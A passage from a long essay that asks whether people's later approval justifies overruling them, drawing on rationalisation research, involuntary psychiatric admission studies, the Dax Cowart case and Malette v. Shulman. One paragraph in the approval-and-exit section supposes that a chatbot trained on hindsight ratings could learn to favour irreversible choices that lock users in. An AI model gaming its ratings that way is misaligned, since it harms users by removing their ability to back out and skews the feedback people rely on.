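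The evidence from these studies is weaker than their fame suggests. After exclusions, the comparison of actual feelings rested on 25 students in the first experiment and 29 in the second, where the result only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Choosing a poster is also a low-stakes decision, and Gilbert and Ebert themselves say that being able to back out is valuable when people know little about an option and could be making a dreadful mistake.

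The participants in these experiments chose their own print or poster. Someone who acts on an endorsement forecast usually chooses for the other person, and people often react angrily when they lose a freedom they thought they had. This raises the question of whether people adjust in the same way to a situation they didn't choose.

Kristin Laurin tested this in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) by comparing people's responses in the days just before and just after three events whose dates they knew in advance: San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property, Ontario's ban on smoking in certain public places, and Donald Trump's inauguration as president. People judged the bottle ban and the new president more favourably once they were in place. After the smoking ban began, Ontario smokers played down how much they had smoked in the places it covered, which made the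 ban look like less of a loss.

The short interval makes this informative, because hardly anyone learns much about a bottle ban's effects in a day or two. The main thing that has changed is that the ban has taken effect. But the shifts were in averages, and plenty of people still disliked Trump. The studies also don't show how long the rise in approval lasts, and it could easily disappear if a ban turned out to be a nuisance.

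### Giving reasons for a view one doesn't hold

Howard gives more weight to later approval if the person can defend it on grounds independent of the treatment. That seems sensible, but experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that people can sometimes produce such a defence very easily.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, including one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. They had rigged the questionnaire so that when a participant turned the page, a patch of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered new ones with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now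 appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers, including two that the researchers had reversed. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Some of them may have been polite, inattentive, or not very committed to their original answer. But the effect can last. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues published two experiments on political opinions, with 140 and 232 participants. People corrected only about half of the altered answers, and a week later their opinions had still moved towards the false ones. Opinions moved considerably more among people asked to give arguments for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it.

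This is a problem for a follow-up survey that asks people to explain why an intervention was right. Their explanations may be fluent and sincere but have played no part in why they approve, and giving them may strengthen the approval. A good argument for surveillance is still good whoever makes it, and one can assess it without knowing where it came from. But being able to produce an argument is weak evidence that someone reached their view by thinking.

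### Approval and the way out

If people like a situation better once they can't leave it, anyone who chooses actions by the approval they predict has a reason to stop people leaving. Suppose a company moves 100 employees to a new pension plan, which 70 like and 30 don't (the numbers are invented). If employees can go back to the old plan, 20 of the 30 do and 10 stay unhappily, so 70 approve of the move. If they can't go back, perhaps half of the 30 come to like the new plan, so 85 approve and 15 are stuck with a plan they hate. A system that maximised later approval would not let employees go back.

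The result also depends on whom the company surveys. If it surveys only those who stayed in the plan, the version that lets people leave scores 70 out of 80, or 88%, and comes out ahead. This gives the better answer here, but only by leaving out the twenty people who most disliked the change, so the method is unreliable.

The same thing could happen in training a chatbot on hindsight ratings. In the study by Liang and colleagues, buyers could return a disappointing television, and the number of returns was one of the best measures of bad advice. A shop that refused returns would lose that measure, and its customers might even grow fonder of their televisions. A system could learn to favor choices that can't be undone, without planning to trap anyone, if those choices get slightly higher ratings.

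The students in Gilbert and Ebert's study failed to predict their own adjustment, but an outsider who had read the paper could have predicted it. So when someone says "I'll hate this" and a forecaster replies "no, you'll be glad", the forecaster may well be right. But if the forecaster's advantage comes from knowing that people get used to what they can't change, it is a poor reason to defer, because the forecaster would have it with bad interventions as well as good ones.

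### When approval comes from learning

The opposite reading is that people often approve later because they know more. A student who dreads a statistics course and is grateful for it three years later has usually found out that statistics is useful, and it would be unreasonable to call that rationalisation. Some of Milgram's participants learned something too. One wrote to Milgram in 1970, while facing the draft and trying to become a conscientious objector, to say that the experiment had made him think about what it means to submit to an authority. He was grateful for a particular lesson, and was about to act on it at some personal sacrifice.

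The two can look identical in a questionnaire, but the right comparison should distinguish them. Learning takes time and depends on what the experience was like, whereas the boost Laurin measured came within days of the change. If approval jumps on the first day of a new rule, before anyone has found out much about it, the rule's merits probably aren't the cause. What participants learned should also persuade people who have nothing to justify. If an outsider hears everything the participants found out and still thinks they had a bad deal, the participants' approval probably comes from something other than learning.

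For an arrangement that is still going on, the most useful comparison is to let a randomly chosen half of the people leave if they want to. Those who can leave will learn at least as much about the arrangement as those who can't. If approval is just as high among them, including the ones who left, then being unable to leave had little effect on the other group's approval. If it's much lower, then much of the other group's approval probably came from having no choice. This test is easy to run for an app or a pension plan, but not for surgery.

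It would not have helped Milgram, because his participants were judging an experiment that had ended months earlier, and they could no longer leave it. He could have varied the report instead, by sending a few hundred people a plain statement that the shocks were fake, along with the same questions, and sending his explanation a month later. If 84% of them had also been glad to have taken part, his defence would have been much stronger, although he would still have needed to ask them whether he was right to run the experiment.

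## Involuntary psychiatric admission and the expectation of thanks

Milgram's participants had volunteered for a different experiment from the one they took part in. Psychiatric patients admitted against their will have usually refused exactly what doctors then do. Since the 1970s, one common defence of overruling them has been that they will be grateful once they are well. Researchers have tested this forecast many times by asking patients afterwards.

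### Stone's test for commitment

Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, proposed what he called the "thank you theory" of civil commitment in his 1975 book *Mental Health and Law*. Civil commitment is the legal power to detain someone in hospital because of mental illness. In a review of the book, Roger Peele (1976) describes the theory as a test of whether a commitment is acceptable, based on whether the former patient, once rational again, would thank the doctors for locking him up and treating him against his will.

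Many American commitment laws required a doctor to find that the patient was dangerous to himself or others. Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict such danger. He also feared that if courts demanded proof of it beyond reasonable doubt, hospitals would release treatable patients and keep untreatable ones. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and to justify commitment by its benefit to the patient.

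The expected thanks was only one part of Stone's test. Jonas Robitscher, in a 1978 review of the same book, quotes a fuller version. Under it, a reasonable man, given the patient's serious illness and suffering, must be willing to give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with a known range of results in similar cases. The illness must be serious and the diagnosis reliable, the patient must be incompetent to refuse, and the institution must be decent and likely to provide treatment. According to Peele, Stone thought patients would be thankful only if the treatment worked.

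The reasonable man is imaginary and doesn't have to spend three weeks on the ward, so he might accept the bargain in a case where the actual patient resents it for the rest of her life. Stone's conditions could still justify committing her. But much of the theory's appeal comes from the idea that real patients later approve of their commitment, so it's fair to check whether they do.

Stone's test might have changed little in practice. *An empirical comparison of the stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* (1989) found 35 patients whom doctors could have committed under his criteria, and 32 of them also met the existing criteria in Massachusetts.

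### What patients said after they went home

The most informative test is *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1999). Between 1992 and 1994, the researchers interviewed 433 patients, 293 admitted voluntarily and 140 involuntarily, at two university hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia within two days of admission. They asked, "Do you believe that you need to be in a hospital?" They interviewed about 62% again a few weeks after discharge, when nobody was legally compelling them to have treatment.

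At admission, 76% of patients thought they needed to be there. The table shows what patients said at the second interview.

| View at admission | Patients | Later said they had needed hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Needed hospital | 198 | 189 (95%) |
| Did not need hospital | 64 | 33 (52%) |
| Did not need it, and felt coerced | 45 | 20 (44%) |
| Did not need it, and did not feel coerced | 18 | 13 (72%) |

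Many of the 64 patients had not been committed against their will, so the result doesn't show that half of all unwilling patients change their minds. In the full sample, 41% of the patients who thought they didn't need hospital had entered voluntarily anyway, perhaps because a relative talked them into it. The thank-you theory is meant to justify committing patients over their objections, and only 39% of the committed patients who had denied needing hospital had changed their minds afterwards.

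If the 64 were split between voluntary and committed patients in the same proportion as the full sample, about 38 had been committed and 26 had not. On that rough assumption, about 15 of the 38 committed patients changed their minds, compared with about 18 of the 26 voluntary patients. The higher rate among voluntary patients raises the average to 52%.

The 39% figure may overstate support for the theory, because the question was about needing hospital. A patient can agree that she needed hospital and still think it was wrong to force her to go. Few people will think the doctors were right to force them into a hospital they didn't need. So the share who endorsed the commitment itself was probably not much above 39%, and could have been well below it.

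In both interviews, Gardner and colleagues asked patients how much influence, control, choice and freedom they had had over the admission, and combined the answers into a score for perceived coercion. The scores rose slightly after treatment, but the change was not statistically significant. Patients' feelings about the admission didn't improve. The researchers concluded that "thank you" is a somewhat misleading name for the theory, since there was little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even if they later decided that they had needed hospital.

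The unchanged scores are also evidence that patients didn't change their minds simply because they were in a better mood by the second interview. A better mood should have made them remember everything about the admission more kindly, including how much say they had. The scores also count somewhat against the idea that patients were just making peace with something they couldn't undo.

Another possibility, which Gardner and colleagues couldn't rule out, is that some of them never fully believed their own denial. A man whose family is pressing him to go into hospital may insist that he is fine while suspecting that he isn't, and find it easier to admit this a month later at home.

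The table also shows that patients who felt coerced were less likely to change their minds. Force may have turned them against the hospital, or the patients most certain they were well may have met with the most force. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that gentler handling would change more patients' minds.

### Who gets asked, and when

Earlier studies had found more encouraging results, but with weaker methods. In 1983, Kane and colleagues interviewed 75 committed patients, then selected 35 who strongly objected to some aspect of their commitment and interviewed them again before discharge. In the second interview, these patients were noticeably more inclined to agree that they should have been committed. Kane and colleagues warned that the change could partly be *regression to the mean*. People's answers vary from day to day, and someone chosen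 for a very hostile answer was probably more hostile than usual that day, so their next answer will tend to be milder even if nothing has happened in between.

Gardner and colleagues tried to follow up all the patients, so they could check whether answers were just changing at random. If they were, about as many patients should have switched in each direction, but 33 switched to thinking they had needed hospital and only 9 switched the other way. This means there was a real shift, although the 39% figure alone can't show it, because it includes only patients who had first said they didn't need hospital.

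Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted the value of being there. Of these, 15 now thought it had helped, or about two in five, which is close to Gardner's figure. But Beck and Golowka had inadvertently been more likely to reinterview patients who did well, so the true share may have been lower. The patients who changed their minds were also more likely to have improved. Beck and Golowka concluded that hospitals should consider involuntary treatment only for major psychiatric disorders, and only where they can offer high-quality treatment.

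Patients in both of these studies answered before or as they left the hospital. Someone who wants to go home has an obvious reason to agree with the people who decide when she can. Gardner and colleagues avoided most of this problem by interviewing patients in the community, through researchers who weren't clinical staff and who promised confidentiality.

No study has avoided the problem of missing patients. The largest, in eleven European countries, identified 4,651 eligible involuntary patients. Of these, 771 were too unwell to take part, 826 refused and many others left before anyone could ask them. Three months after admission, 1,497 patients said whether it had been right, and 63% thought so. Patients who hate psychiatrists have a good reason to avoid psychiatric researchers, so the missing patients may have disapproved more often. The true figure would be 20% if all of them disapproved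 and 88% if all of them approved. Neither extreme is likely, but the same worst-case calculation for Milgram's participants left at least 69% of them glad.

### Patients who recover the ability to decide

Stone's theory concerns what patients say once they are rational again, but most surveys don't check whether patients are rational when they answer. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London did, by assessing patients for *mental capacity*, the legal test of whether someone can make a particular decision. The test covers whether the person can understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to them, reason about it and express a choice.

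Of 200 patients interviewed at admission, 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. The researchers saw 94 of them again after a month, or at discharge if that came sooner, and 35 had regained capacity. Of those 35, 29 (83%) said that the right decisions had been made on their behalf. Among the 21 who had been formally detained, 19 agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it.

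This result is the best evidence for the thank-you theory. The question was about the decisions, so it comes closer to measuring later endorsement than Gardner's question about need. The people answering it were also able to decide for themselves again. Formal detention made no clear difference to the answers.

But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient doesn't know whether that patient will be one of the 35. Most of the patients seen again hadn't regained capacity, and of those, only 20 of the 49 who could answer the question said yes. Together, the two groups give 49 out of 84, or 58%, which is the more relevant figure for a forecast made at admission. Some of these patients were still in hospital and may have said what they thought would get them out, although the interviewer stressed that he was independent of the doctors treating them.

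There is also a risk of circularity. Appreciating one's situation is part of the capacity test, so a patient who still insists that she was never ill is more likely both to fail it and to think that the doctors were wrong. Some patients who disagreed may therefore have been excluded before the 83% was calculated. The researchers assessed capacity before asking for patients' views, which makes it less likely that the views influenced the assessment but doesn't remove the overlap between the two.

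### The same question in eleven countries

The European researchers asked every patient, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and anything above 5 counted as right. Overall, 55% considered their admission right after one month and 63% after three.

Half of the patients were still in hospital at one month and only 14% at three months. If patients had mainly been approving to get out, approval should have fallen as they left. But they also had more time to recover, which may have hidden such a fall.

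At three months, 86% of patients in Naples thought their admission had been right, compared with 54% in east London and 46% in Örebro, Sweden. Approval in Örebro had fallen from 58% at one month, though only 54 patients answered there. Age, sex, diagnosis and symptom severity didn't explain the differences between countries.

The usual explanation for the thank-you theory is that acute illness stops people from seeing that they need care, and that they see it once the illness lifts. But that alone shouldn't make approval vary so much between countries. The hospitals, the law or local habits of answering questionnaires must matter too. The researchers counted how many of seven legal protections, such as a court decision and guaranteed legal support, each country gave patients. Germany had all seven and 70% approval, and England had one and 54%, but Sweden, with five, and Italy, with three,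 didn't fit that pattern.

Approval doesn't necessarily keep growing, either. Of 396 involuntary patients whom researchers reached across England a year after admission, only 40% thought the admission had been justified. At three months, the figure had been 50% in a largely overlapping group of English hospitals. The two surveys didn't reach exactly the same people, so approval may not have fallen, but the figures don't support the idea that everyone eventually approves.

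It is hard to predict which patients will approve. In the European study, patients who lived alone were less likely to think the admission right, but in the English one-year study their odds of thinking it justified were nearly twice those of patients who lived with others. Satisfaction with treatment in the first week was a more useful predictor in the English study. Each extra point on a ten-point scale raised the odds of later approval by about a quarter.

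How hospitals treated patients after admission also made some difference. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016), which seems to draw on many of the same European patients, found that 57.7% of those whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission at three months, compared with 64.6% of the rest. The gap is smaller than one might expect, and seclusion and physical restraint had no clear effect.

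### "I needed help, but not this"

A single percentage is hard to interpret, partly because some patients have mixed views about their admission. In open-ended interviews for *Psychiatric patients’ views on why their involuntary hospitalisation was right or wrong*, Katsakou, Rose and colleagues (2012) found a group who believed that they had needed urgent treatment and that the hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that help at home or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. Patients who thought their admission was simply wrong also said that something less coercive would have worked, and they felt that their independence was now permanently under threat.

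The same attitude appears in more recent work. Many of the patients interviewed for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) acknowledged in retrospect that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, especially to restore their nutrition, but still viewed it negatively overall. *Compulsory Psychiatric Treatment at Home in the Netherlands* (2026) describes a woman whom a team medicated by force where she lived, with police present. She was satisfied with how it had gone and glad she had not had to leave, but she was still angry about her earlier forced admissions. She is only one patient, but unlike almost everyone in the surveys, she had experienced both forced admission and forced treatment at home.

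Patients with schizophrenia can be much less forgiving. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients at discharge. Doctors had admitted them because they couldn't look after themselves and risked getting much worse, though they posed no immediate danger to anyone. Stone's theory should matter most for such patients, since benefit is the only ground for admitting them. None thought the whole admission had been necessary or saw it as an act of care. Some had improved, but they credited good contact with staff and other patients. The sample is far too small to estimate how common these views are.

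Patients can also approve of an admission with little evidence of their own that it was needed. A patient quoted in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories* (2025) was too confused at the time to judge his state, but accepted that the admission had to happen. "If everyone says so, then who am I?" he added. He was warmly positive about the help he got, and may well have been right to trust other people's account. But in a survey, his approval would count as confirmation of the doctors' judgement, even though he was partly repeating that judgement.

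*Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent review, covering 291 studies based on interviews and similar methods. At least one patient reported a negative experience in 279 of the studies, and at least one reported a positive experience in 167. For involuntary admission, the review compares studies done during the stay with studies done afterwards. The share of studies with any positive reports was only 2.5% higher afterwards, though one might expect a larger increase if patients commonly came to approve of their admission.

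This is weak evidence against Stone, because a study counts as positive whether one patient was glad or all of them were. If the share of glad patients in a typical study doubled from 30% to 60%, this measure might hardly change. Nyttingnes and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as counts of patients.

None of these studies includes the views of people whom doctors decided not to admit. Some of them may be just as glad they were left alone, and others may wish someone had stepped in. Research described in a blog post, *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, suggests a way to find out. Emanuel and colleagues (2025) used the fact that some doctors hospitalise far more readily than others. The least ready hospitalised 11% of the people they evaluated, while 46 doctors hospitalised everyone. For patients on whom doctors would disagree, being hospitalised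 raised the chance of being charged with a violent crime within three months from 3.3% to 5.9%, and the chance of dying by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%.

These figures apply only to borderline cases, and hospital may do a great deal of good in clearer ones. But they cast doubt on whether borderline cases meet Stone's condition that treatment must be likely to help, and surveys of later approval can't include the people who died. Researchers could use the same method to settle what the surveys leave open. They could interview patients in borderline cases, some who happened to see a doctor reluctant to admit and some who happened to see one who admitted readily, and ask both groups whether the decision had been right.

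### What later approval can show

Gardner and colleagues interpret their results using a 1993 argument by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. Suppose a hospital treats a hundred patients who refuse, and a reasonable number of them approve afterwards. Wertheimer thinks this later approval is evidence about the refusals, though it does not turn them into consent. If people in that condition often reject what they later judge they needed, the doctors may have been right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal".

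This is more careful than the thank-you theory because it uses approval only as a sign of something else. It depends on the later judgement being the better one. The Maudsley study helps support that assumption by showing that most patients who regain the ability to decide agree with what the doctors did.

Wertheimer's argument leaves open what a reasonable number is, and Gardner and colleagues point out that readers will interpret their results differently depending on the answer. The answer presumably depends on what is at stake. If honouring a refusal would probably mean the patient's death, 39% might be plenty, but if it would mean a few more miserable weeks at home, 80% might be too low. In that case, though, the justification rests mostly on the expected harm and fairly little on the approval rate.

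If many patients were wrong to refuse, a doctor can conclude that refusals made in this state are unreliable in general, but some of the people refusing are right. Gardner and colleagues accept that some of the patients who never changed their minds may have been in hospital because of a clinical error, but had no way to identify which ones.

Later approval doesn't undo the coercion either. Gardner and colleagues interpret patients' objections to commitment as partly a moral response to losing their dignity and their say in what happens, and good results don't resolve that objection. A woman who agrees that she needed to be in hospital may still be owed an apology for the way the police took her there.

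### The patient who will not come round

Suppose a man tells the doctor who is about to commit him that he isn't ill and will never be grateful. The doctor shouldn't reply "you'll thank me later", but could honestly tell him that, on Gardner's figures, about two in five committed patients who felt as he does said afterwards that they had needed to be there, and the rest did not. So he is more likely than not to go on thinking that he didn't need hospital, and even if he changes his mind, he may not thank anyone.

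It would be worse to reply that if he is ungrateful, he must still be ill. The thank-you theory makes this reply tempting, because it counts the thanks of patients who have recovered their rationality, and it is easy to decide that anyone who withholds thanks hasn't recovered. The nine Danish patients denied that they had been psychotic and described themselves as angry, stressed or entirely well. A psychiatrist may reasonably suspect that some of them lacked insight into their illness. But if disapproval is always treated as a symptom, no survey could count against the theory. The Maudsley study at least allowed for disagreement. Six of the 35 patients who had regained capacity did not say that the right decisions had been taken, and nobody can dismiss their answers as incompetent.

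The doctor still has other reasons, such as what the illness is likely to do to the patient, how well the treatment usually works, and why nothing less drastic would be enough. That last reason needs particular care, because so many patients who later object say that something less drastic would have worked. If the patient has been ill before, he may also have recorded what he wants done, which is a better guide than other patients' answers. Good reasons can justify the admission even if he always resents it, and a forecast that he will approve doesn't make up for poor ones.

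## Dax Cowart and patients saved against their refusal

Dax Cowart spent over a year asking doctors to let him die after he was badly burned. A psychiatrist who overrules a patient can usually say that illness had affected the patient's judgement, but this was much harder to say about Cowart, because two psychiatrists had found him competent to decide. The doctors went on treating him, and he lived for another 45 years. He came to enjoy his life but never accepted that the doctors had been right.

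### Fourteen months of treatment

On July 25, 1973, Cowart and his father were trying to start their car after looking at some land in East Texas. They didn't know that propane was leaking from a pipeline beneath them. According to his New York Times obituary, *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients’ Rights, Dies at 71* (2019), the engine finally sparked and the gas exploded. Cowart ran almost half a mile through the fire until he met a farmer and asked him for a gun. His father died in an ambulance.

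Cowart was 25, a former Air Force pilot who had played football and ridden in rodeos. The burns covered about 65% of his body. The fire blinded him and destroyed most of his ears, eyelids, nose and lips. He lost all his fingers except part of one thumb. The worst pain came when staff lowered him into a tank of bleach solution to disinfect the burns. He said it felt like alcohol on raw flesh, even after heavy doses of morphine.

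Cowart told anyone who would listen that he didn't want treatment. After eight months in a Dallas burn unit, he went to a rehabilitation hospital in Houston, where he refused to continue. Parsi and Winslade, in *Why Dax’s Case Still Matters*, report that the doctor there agreed to stop. His mother and his attorney then took him, against his will, to a burn unit in Galveston.

Almost a year after the explosion, the hospital in Galveston called in a psychiatrist, Robert White. Cowart later said that the doctors wanted White to declare him incompetent. White found him "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill". A second psychiatrist agreed that he was competent, but the treatment continued.

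Cowart had no practical way to enforce his refusal. In *Confronting Death*, a 1996 public dialogue with Burt, he recalled that he asked the lawyer handling his injury claim for help, and the lawyer refused. Staff told him there were no pay phones on the floor, that burn patients couldn't go down to the lobby, and that the phone at the nurses' station was for staff only. A letter he dictated to a nurse ended up in his doctor's file. White eventually found him a lawyer, who visited once and never got back to him.

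Charles Baxter, who oversaw much of Cowart's care in Dallas, didn't think Cowart really wanted to die. He compared Cowart to a child who says no to an injection but holds out his arm for it. There is a little evidence for this in an interview with Parsi (2001), in *Through the Patient's Eyes*, where Cowart recalled a doctor in Dallas who had offered to sew his eyelids shut or leave them open. Cowart asked which would give him the better chance of seeing, which would matter little to someone who expected to die soon. But he may simply have expected the doctors to keep him alive whatever he said. He also fought the staff physically with everything he had, which doesn't fit Baxter's comparison well.

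### Glad to be alive and still opposed

For years after he left hospital, Cowart was depressed and could hardly sleep, and he attempted suicide twice. He said life became really worth living only after about seven years, when White helped him sleep better. He earned a law degree in 1986, studying from recordings because he was blind and couldn't read Braille, and practised as a trial lawyer. He also took up karate and wrote poetry. He divorced twice, and in 2003 he married Samantha Berryessa, also a lawyer. He died of cancer in 2019, aged 71.

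At the end of a 1984 documentary about his case, Cowart said, "I'm enjoying life now, and it feels good to be alive," but added that it had still been wrong to force the treatment on him. Twelve years later, an audience member asked if he was glad that the doctors had fought his request to die. He replied that he was grateful they had honestly meant to help, but "I'm not glad they forcibly treated me".

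Suppose one of Cowart's doctors had predicted in 1973 that he would be glad to be alive and would think they had been right to treat him. The first prediction would have been right, although it would have looked wrong for most of the 1970s. The second would have been wrong, because he never came to think so. Someone who asked only whether he was happy would have counted him as a success.

He may not even have been glad in Harman's stricter sense of preferring what happened to the alternative, because what happened included the pain. Several times a year, he asked himself whether, knowing how his life had turned out, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die if it all happened again. He always answered yes, and said he wouldn't want to go through such pain again. A news report reprinted in Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent* describes him as still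 wishing that the doctors had let him die. He seems to have thought that his life was very good but not worth the pain he had endured to have it.

Cowart later freely admitted that he had been wrong to believe, while in hospital, that life as a blind and disabled man wouldn't be worth living. But he said this belief had been a distant second among his reasons for refusing treatment. The main one was the pain, and he continued to think the treatment had been as bad as he said at the time. In this he differs from the driver in Dworkin's example, who won't wear a seat belt but whom Dworkin expects to admit after a crash that buckling up wasn't so much trouble.

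If anything, Cowart's later self was worse placed to judge the pain than the man in the tank had been. He thought that the mind mercifully blocks much of it out, and that even he couldn't fully appreciate what a patient on a burn ward was going through. A premise of the argument from later approval is that the later self is better informed, which was true of Cowart about disability but not about the pain.

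Cowart already disapproved of being treated against his will in 1974, when he was in a hospital bed and had no career to protect. His later fame therefore can't explain why he first held this opinion, though it may have given him reasons to keep it. He lectured on it for decades, and people tend to bring their views into line with what they have said in public.

### Robert Burt's case for delay

Robert Burt, a law professor at Yale, spoke alongside Cowart in 1996. He agreed with Cowart that doctors had been disrespectful to patients and that the final choice belonged to the patient. They disagreed about how a doctor should first respond to "I don't want treatment". Burt thought the doctor must ask why and, if the answer seems mistaken, argue strenuously against it.

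Burt's main reason was that a newly disabled person still has the attitudes of someone who isn't disabled. Cowart had been proud of his body, and then lost much of its use in an instant. He told White that he didn't want to go on "as a blind and a cripple", and told his mother that all he would be able to do was sell pencils on a street corner. Burt wanted to know how many blind or disabled people Cowart had met. Cowart might have been refusing a life that existed mainly in his imagination, and nobody could correct his idea of it in ten minutes, or even a day, when he was in agony and had just lost his father.

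*Consent To Die*, a Seattle Times essay published in 1996, two days before the dialogue, describes a simpler case that raises the same worry. If a patient refuses life support because he wrongly believes he has no real chance of recovery, and his doctor makes no reasonable attempt to correct him, he has hardly consented to die.

In return, Burt expected a doctor who says "give me time" to spend that time with the patient and use it to get the pain under control. If that fails, the doctor must come back, admit it, and accept that the patient has had enough. Burt also rejected any presumption that people in severe pain are incompetent. In his view, they need company and repeated reassurance because they find it hard to believe that anyone will help.

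Cowart agreed with some of this. He didn't want doctors to say "it's your decision" and walk away. If he were advising a patient like himself, he would ask about the pain, describe what might be possible, and say that his own recovery had taken seven years. He was also willing to have "a lively debate". On this approach, a doctor can properly use a forecast of approval by sharing it with the patient, who can then decide how much weight to give it.

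Cowart also gave an example of persuasion working. He had refused surgery on his hands because earlier operations had hurt so much. A medical student visited him every day, got to know him, and asked whether he would agree to the surgery if someone could keep him out of pain. The director of the burn ward then promised to do everything he safely could to prevent the pain. Cowart agreed to the operation, and the director kept his word.

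They couldn't settle when the discussion has to end. Cowart said that with pain like his, an hour was an eternity, and he would allow one day at most. Without such pain, he might accept weeks or even months, but not years. He was willing to give up some of his freedom in return for better decisions. But he expected doctors to use all the time they were allowed, and he didn't see how a patient who had agreed to listen could later make them stop. Parsi and Winslade give this suspicion some support by repeating what the philosopher Greg Pence heard a burn doctor in Alabama say of his patients: "They all want to die, and I just ignore them."

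Burt's argument is strong against a doctor who gives up too quickly, but it doesn't defend what happened to Cowart. Nobody called a psychiatrist for almost a year, and the one who came wasn't there to help Cowart think. Cowart later found out that the staff could have done much more for his pain. He said he might have been persuaded to accept treatment if both problems had been fixed. Burt's delay also forces more of the refused treatment on a burn patient, because the staff have to keep putting him in the tank to keep him alive during the discussion.

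### A survivor who endorsed the decision

Gerrek (2018), in *Getting Past Dax*, objects that medical ethics has paid too much attention to Cowart. Andrea Rubin suffered burns to 58% of her body in a car fire in 2014 and lost part of an arm. Doctors sedated her for about two months, while her friends begged them to let her die, saying she wouldn't want to live like that. Her father insisted on treatment. Rubin now thinks her friends correctly predicted what she would have said, but that the doctors were right to ignore them.

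Rubin fully endorses her treatment in retrospect, though she would have refused it. But her reason is that she couldn't make medical decisions, even for weeks after the sedation ended. Her view is compatible with Cowart's, since he objects to overruling a patient who can decide. However, she doubts that anyone with injuries like theirs can decide so early. That may be true of Cowart's first weeks, but White examined him much later. Rubin also says that the burn team managed her pain well, and Parsi and Winslade point out that forty years of medical progress separate the two cases.

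Gerrek also cites a study by Brewster and colleagues, who interviewed only six people, two to nine years after they were severely burned. All six were comfortable with the decisions made for them in intensive care, and none thought that withdrawing support would have been right in their own case. So doctors who predict that new burn patients will approve may well be right more often than not. Cowart doubted that a doctor could ever be absolutely sure that a patient wouldn't change his mind.

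### The card in Mrs Malette's purse

No court ever ruled on Cowart's refusal. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal ruled on a case where the treatment was quick and skilful and the patient recovered well.

In June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake after a head-on collision that killed her husband. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness and refusing blood "under any circumstances", though it allowed substitutes such as saline. David Shulman, the emergency doctor, tried a substitute first. When her condition got worse, he gave her blood. Her daughter arrived some three hours later and told him to stop, but he carried on. Malette recovered and sued him.

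The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith, and may well have saved Malette's life. The judge also found him liable for *battery*, which means intentionally touching someone without consent in a way that is harmful or offensive to a reasonable sense of dignity, and awarded Malette 20,000 dollars. The appeal court upheld both the finding of liability and the award.

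Without the card, the law would have protected Shulman. It lets a doctor treat someone without consent in an emergency if the patient can't decide, nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available, and waiting would risk death or serious injury. It also requires that a reasonable person would agree to the treatment and that this patient probably would too. This last condition is a forecast of what the patient would say now if she could speak, not of whether she would approve later. Malette had already given her answer on the card, so Shulman didn't need to guess it.

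Shulman argued that he had good reason to doubt the card. The patient might have left the religion, signed under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks, or she might have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. The judges replied that all this was speculation. He could have treated her as in any other emergency if he'd had real evidence that the card didn't express her wishes, but he had none, and her carrying the card suggested that she still meant it. They also held that the card was binding even though no doctor had been able to advise her, since she had written it for exactly that situation. Under the ruling, if a doctor obeys such a card and the patient dies, her family can't sue on the ground that she would have changed her mind.

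This reasoning doesn't depend on whether Malette was glad to be alive. As the court described her faith, accepting blood would make her lose her chance of resurrection and eternal life, and a good recovery couldn't show that this belief was mistaken. Cowart's gloomy view of blindness, by contrast, was a prediction about his own life that turned out to be wrong.

### The wrong that remains

Shulman's lawyer argued that a battery with such a good result deserved only token damages. The appeal court saw some merit in this but left the award alone, because Malette had suffered mentally and emotionally. The transfusions hadn't injured her or slowed her recovery. Her remaining complaint was that a doctor had knowingly overruled her decision about her own body. Cowart, who also went through fourteen months of pain, had the same complaint. He said the doctors had treated him like a small child whose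 wishes didn't matter.

A later benefit can make up for a harm if the person agreed to the exchange. Cowart and Malette had both refused it.

The most serious reply is that a patient who is wrongly treated can complain about it for decades, as Cowart did, but one who is wrongly allowed to die never can. Suppose that 100 burn patients refuse treatment and that 90 of them would later approve of having been treated (the numbers are invented). Doctors who treated them all would hear from ten angry people, while doctors who respected every refusal would hear no complaints from their patients, even though 90 had lost lives they would have valued. Gerrek makes a similar point when she warns that listening only to Cowart could cost good and happy lives. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* goes further, arguing that the principled objections to overruling competent adults for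 their own good all fail, even for someone who accepts a right to self-determination.

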